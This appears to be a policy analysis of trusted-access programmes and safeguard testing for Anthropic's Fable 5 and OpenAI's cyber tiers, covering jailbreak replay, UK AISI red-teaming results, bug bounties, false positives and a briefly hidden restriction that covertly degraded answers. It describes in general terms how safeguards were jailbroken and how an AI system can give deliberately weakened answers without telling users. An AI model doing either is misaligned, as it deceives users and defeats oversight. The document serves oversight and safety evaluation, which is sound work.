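State-backed attackers are the hardest to screen out. A one-year-old company with two certified testers and a client reference may be genuine, but an intelligence service could set up one like it. The US government's part in reviewing Specialized Access should help, since the government may know about front companies that Anthropic doesn't know about. The tier below has no such review, though it gives nearly the full capability in Anthropic's own test. Anterola and colleagues also assumed that trusted access would hinder state-backed teams far less than it would hinder low-skilled attackers.

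### Complaints and replies

Security teams' first complaint is delay. During an intrusion, a two-day review is useless to a company that has not already joined, and two weeks or more is too long for a tester whose contract starts on Monday. After Anthropic approves them, cloud customers wait about five more business days for Mythos. The AI companies can answer that anyone may apply before an emergency and that the public models still handle routine defensive work. That is a fair reply to a large company with a security department, but a small company often doesn't learn that it needs help until after a break-in.

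Privacy is a second objection. Persona, an outside identity company, checks the documents of OpenAI's individual applicants, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their devices. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. The stored prompts may describe unrepaired flaws, which anyone who stole the prompts could try to exploit. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic expected to introduce this in the autumn, but in early December its help page still described it as forthcoming.

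OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might be unavailable to customers with zero data retention, and these customers must now set up a separate safety process to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Small teams and people working alone have the strongest reason to complain. Independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later repair, yet neither company lets them apply for its more permissive tiers. OpenAI's individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and Daybreak is not available in every region. Some extra caution is justified, since an individual has no colleagues to confirm a claim and no employer with a reputation to lose. A complete bar is harder to defend, because the same researcher could qualify as an employee of a two-person firm.

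Anthropic has tried to help excluded defenders in other ways. It put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, and Anthropic (2026) introduced free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. These measures reach people who would never pass a Red Team review, but give them findings and assistance rather than the freedom to investigate as they choose.

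Mistakes can also be difficult to correct. In August 2026 OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. One user, writing in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), had been approved for more than a month, verified again at OpenAI's request and was then ruled ineligible. OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals at the time. It has since apologised for the fault and offers some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has not said whether the fault had let in people it should have turned away, so the affected users have no way to know whether their original approval or their later rejection was the mistake.

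### Private companies as gatekeepers

All of these complaints raise the question of who should decide who gets access. OpenAI itself took the critics' side in April, writing that it did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, as saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Axios contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview.

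The companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic opened its programme to individuals and published detailed criteria. OpenAI promised clear, objective rules, but its help pages now list an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the factors it considers. This requires a judgement about merit, and a hospital's two-person security team could easily score worse than a famous vendor. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

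Unless a developer gives a capability to everyone or to nobody, it has to decide who qualifies. Published criteria and the chance to apply again, which Anthropic allows after seven days, make that decision less arbitrary. Helton compares AI companies with banks. American law requires banks to know their customers and makes them liable if they ignore obvious signs of crime, whereas AI companies set their own standards. Helton wonders whether they adopted verification for safety or to protect themselves if a victim sues, and expects the first lawsuit to show whether weak checks would protect them.

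The US government is the only public authority with a role in Specialized Access. A foreign grid operator that wants to test its own network therefore depends on a review by a US company and the US government, and Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree.

### Evidence on benefits and misuse

According to Anthropic, vetted partners in its Glasswing programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them were critical or of high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports the company's estimate that the true impact is at least five times higher, since only some partners answered its survey. However, the partners classified their own findings, and the figures count vulnerabilities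 found rather than repaired. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme has not reduced cyber risk enough.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published any measurement of misuse by verified users. The enforcement totals Anthropic issues every six months do not separate verified accounts from the rest. Its tests of the tiers measure how a model behaves under each setting, not how honest the approved people are, and Helton's ransomware is a single case in which nobody was harmed. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because the new tiers are only months old and the people most likely to misuse them are also the best at hiding it. To judge the schemes, outsiders would need at least the number of approved users in each tier, the number removed for misuse, and how long each removed user had access before the developer noticed the misuse.

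## Testing the fix and loosening it

Vetted users regain a blocked capability while everyone else waits until the developer knows that the restriction works and can narrow it. Staff have to test whether attackers can still get past the restriction and whether it blocks so much harmless work that ordinary users give up on the model.

### Replaying the finding and its variants

Staff start by rerunning the original prompts on the public version. A few refusals are weak evidence that the fix works. If a jailbreak fails n times in a row, the highest success rate p consistent with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 26% after 10 failures and about 1% after 300. Anthropic would therefore need at least a few hundred runs to support its claim that its June classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't say how many it did.

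A replay shows only that staff have closed the route they already know about. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and try them on other companies' models. It also recommends that assessors record whether a jailbreak works on a single question, in a longer conversation or throughout a long agent task. Staff can use these three categories to choose variants to test. A classifier trained on single questions may well miss an agent that reaches the same result in many small steps.

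On long tasks, testers also need to know when the block arrives. Anthropic ran Fable 5's launch safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. According to Anthropic, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Most blocks came early, but a model may do useful work for an attacker in 27 turns, so testers should record how far it had got when it was blocked.

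A failed attack is evidence that the safeguards work only if the model could otherwise have done the task. Anthropic therefore gave its testers tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed at one, it had probably refused or been blocked.

Staff also have to repeat the tests wherever customers can reach the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. A fix that works on the developer's own website may be missing from a partner's cloud service.

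### Outside testers

Staff who built a repair under pressure have reason to want it to pass testing, so outside testing matters more after an emergency than before an ordinary release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time. Next, it gathers evidence, partly through third parties, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, ideally after outsiders have criticised its reasoning.

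If a developer skips the first step and has no written requirement, its staff cannot say whether stopping a technique 99% of the time is enough. That rate might be enough for a jailbreak that yields minor coding help, but it probably isn't for one that yields a pathogen design in a single answer.

Two government bodies tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports that researchers from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the June repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement on Fable 5. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's collaboration is older. Its *Strengthening our safeguards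 through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving US and UK government testers access at various stages of development.

The public therefore has only Anthropic's summary of the American verdict, without the methods or the number of attempts. CAISI belongs to the department that had just imposed the export controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. That makes the verdict more credible if Anthropic relayed it accurately, which outsiders can't check.

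The British results are more informative because Anthropic's system card quotes the UK institute directly. Within a few hours, AISI's testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI called these interim results from a short testing period and warned against comparing the times with those for other models.

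Anthropic expected its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. According to AISI, they fell well short of this for single questions and roughly met it for complete attacks. AISI tested the launch version, so its findings are not evidence about the classifier Anthropic added in June.

### Rewards for the next bypass

Attackers keep trying after pre-release testing ends, so developers can pay outsiders to continue looking for weaknesses. To test cyberattack safeguards, Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan ran a private competition against Fable 5 and a public one against Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards. The public competition had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, four days before launch. Using Opus 4.8, the weaker model, limited the damage a successful entrant could do, but the results apply only roughly to Fable 5 because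 a probe has to be trained separately for each model.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers biological threats and runs all year. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with the live classifiers, so they can start attacking a repair as soon as Anthropic applies it. The company also occasionally runs contests on classifiers it has not yet launched, which would suit a fix that staff have finished but don't yet trust.

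Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. In their AI Frontiers article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such terms keep the public and policymakers from seeing how quickly companies respond. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reports that developers dispute the severity of even an established organisation's findings, set their own timetables and do not guarantee a fix. Other companies offer less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

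Some secrecy is reasonable, because a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want researchers to be free to warn governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period. They also propose an independent body that would grade reports and publish how long each developer took to repair each model. Those repair times would be especially useful to outsiders because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a repair by a set deadline.

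### Ordinary use and a date for review

Staff need a written list of what a fix should allow before they can tell whether it blocks too much. Anthropic published one for Fable 5's cyber classifiers after the June repair. The benign work it lists includes debugging, secure coding, patch management, log analysis and reverse-engineering malware, and Anthropic expects any block on this work to be a false positive. Staff can turn each item into test requests and run them before and after every change. Customers can do the same and report any that are blocked.

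Developers tend to report how well a repair works but not its drawbacks. The GovAI report recommends reporting both, including false positives on harmless prompts and a separate result for each category of biological risk. In June, Anthropic published only the success rate.

Once the fix is live, staff track how often it blocks requests, on which subjects and for which customers. A fall in blocks can mislead them, because people stop asking when the model keeps refusing. If a biologist goes back to an older model, the count falls even though the classifier is no better. Staff can avoid this error by also rerunning a fixed set of requests.

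When the developer imposes a restriction, it should also set a date to review it. Otherwise, the restriction can stay in place because nobody has time to argue for removing it. If the capability could kill people, the restriction should continue until staff decide to change it, because a busy team could let an automatic expiry date pass without checking. For minor harms, it is reasonable to let the restriction expire unless staff renew it. Staff may also need to bring a review forward if a competitor releases an equally capable model, because the restriction then prevents less harm.

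Anthropic promised in June to refine the cyber classifier but gave no date. By 1 September, it reported that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. The June repair had raised false positives above the launch level, so the new rate more than reverses that increase. Coding customers faced the extra false positives for up to two months.

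### The biology safeguards of Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately made its biology block too broad from the start. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such work from medicine. Even experts find the distinction hard. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

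The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the classifier was ready. The block sent biologists' questions to Opus 4.8, which they already had, so they were no worse off than before the launch. They just didn't get the improvement that other users got. This made the broad block easier to justify than blocking a capability that people already relied on.

Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, retrained the classifier, and then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic released the retrained classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the model's launch, though the model had been in service for only about 40 of those days. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

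The users who benefit most ask everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, what might cause a symptom or how a cell works. Healthcare professionals also get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still sends requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

That excludes the people the model could help most. Anthropic claimed at launch that the unrestricted version sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Drug researchers now depend on a separate vetting programme for the life sciences.

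The 85% figure is encouraging for ordinary users but doesn't show whether the looser classifier is safe. It counts all biology fallbacks, so a careless change could produce the same fall as a careful one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Harmless requests sent to the weaker model | Dual-use research | Harmful requests | All fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
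| After a careful change | 50 | 90 | 10 | 150 |
| After a careless change | 85 | 60 | 5 | 150 |

Both changes cut fallbacks by 85%, but the careless one lets through half of the harmful requests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which suggests its change was closer to the careful one. But Anthropic gives no catch rate, and "generally" could mean that the classifier now misses some requests it used to catch.

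A developer can check this with little effort by running the old classifier in the background alongside the new one. Reviewers then read only the requests that the old version would have blocked and the new one allows. In the careless case there are 850 of these, of which 35 are harmful or dual-use. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those 35, enough to alert the reviewers. In the careful case, the sample would contain none.

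Staff also have to test the fallback model. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch but to Opus 5 by August, so people the classifier still caught were getting answers from a stronger model. Anthropic states that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability. If Opus 5 had that capability, changing the fallback would have weakened the safeguard without any change to the classifier.

Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September, while admitting some uncertainty about how far the newer model could help develop novel weapons. That suggests the company had found no serious problem in the first weeks after the change, though Anthropic itself would have had to disclose one.

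### Visible and hidden restrictions

Anthropic imposed its hidden restriction on help with developing advanced language models because it feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said these limits "will not be visible to the user".

Fable 5 would have kept answering such requests, but less well. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training, according to a list that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic expected the limits to affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests.

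The argument for hiding a restriction is that a notice helps attackers. CNAS describes newer automated attacks that improve using only a model's responses, and a clear refusal is easy to learn from. A rival who receives a plausible but mediocre answer may not notice anything wrong and may waste weeks on it. Anthropic argued more generally that a written ban on using Claude to build competing models restrains only people who obey it, so the company also needed a technical limit.

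The deception works equally well on honest users. A researcher who gets weak code from Fable 5 cannot tell whether the problem was difficult, the model made a mistake or the developer interfered. Since nobody outside the developer knows which answers are affected, everyone working near the restricted subject has to doubt every answer. Academics who compare models would unknowingly publish wrong results.

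Anthropic's version was particularly hard to defend because the company had announced the restriction in the system card, so rivals knew to check their results against another model. Ordinary users learned only that some of their answers might be worse than they looked.

The protest began within hours of the launch. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that critics included people who usually support the company's approach to safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for research while hindering that research elsewhere. Understanding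 AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried about the effect on academic research.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after launch. Requests flagged by the classifier now go visibly to an Opus model, as they do in the other restricted subjects. The change did not satisfy critics such as Howard, because the restriction remains. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* takes the middle position, which seems right, that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the limit but made a serious mistake in hiding it. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. That is a drawback, but users can report false positives that they can see.

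A less harmful way to keep attackers uncertain is to tell users that a request was blocked without revealing the classifier's threshold or the signals it uses. Anthropic's reward programme similarly forbids participants to reveal details of the classifiers. Brief secrecy may also be justified during an investigation, when a notice would warn a criminal group before staff have found all of its accounts. Even then, refusing without giving a reason would be better than secretly giving worse answers, and the secrecy should apply only to the suspected accounts.

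The notice users need depends on how they reach the model. At launch, Anthropic's apps showed users which model had answered. By default, companies using the main API received a refusal with a category for the reason, and could write their own code to try another model. If they chose automatic fallback, the response recorded any switch to another model. This lets a business handle a block, but its customers learn of it only if the business tells them. If a hospital has tested its software on Fable 5, both the hospital and its doctors should know when a different model has produced an answer.

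Researchers also need a dated record of changes. Anyone who measured Fable 5's knowledge of biology in July and again in late August would probably have got very different results, even though the model's name was the same. Anthropic announced the August change and keeps a list of corrections at the front of its system card. If each answer also came with a version number for the safeguards, researchers could say exactly what they had tested.
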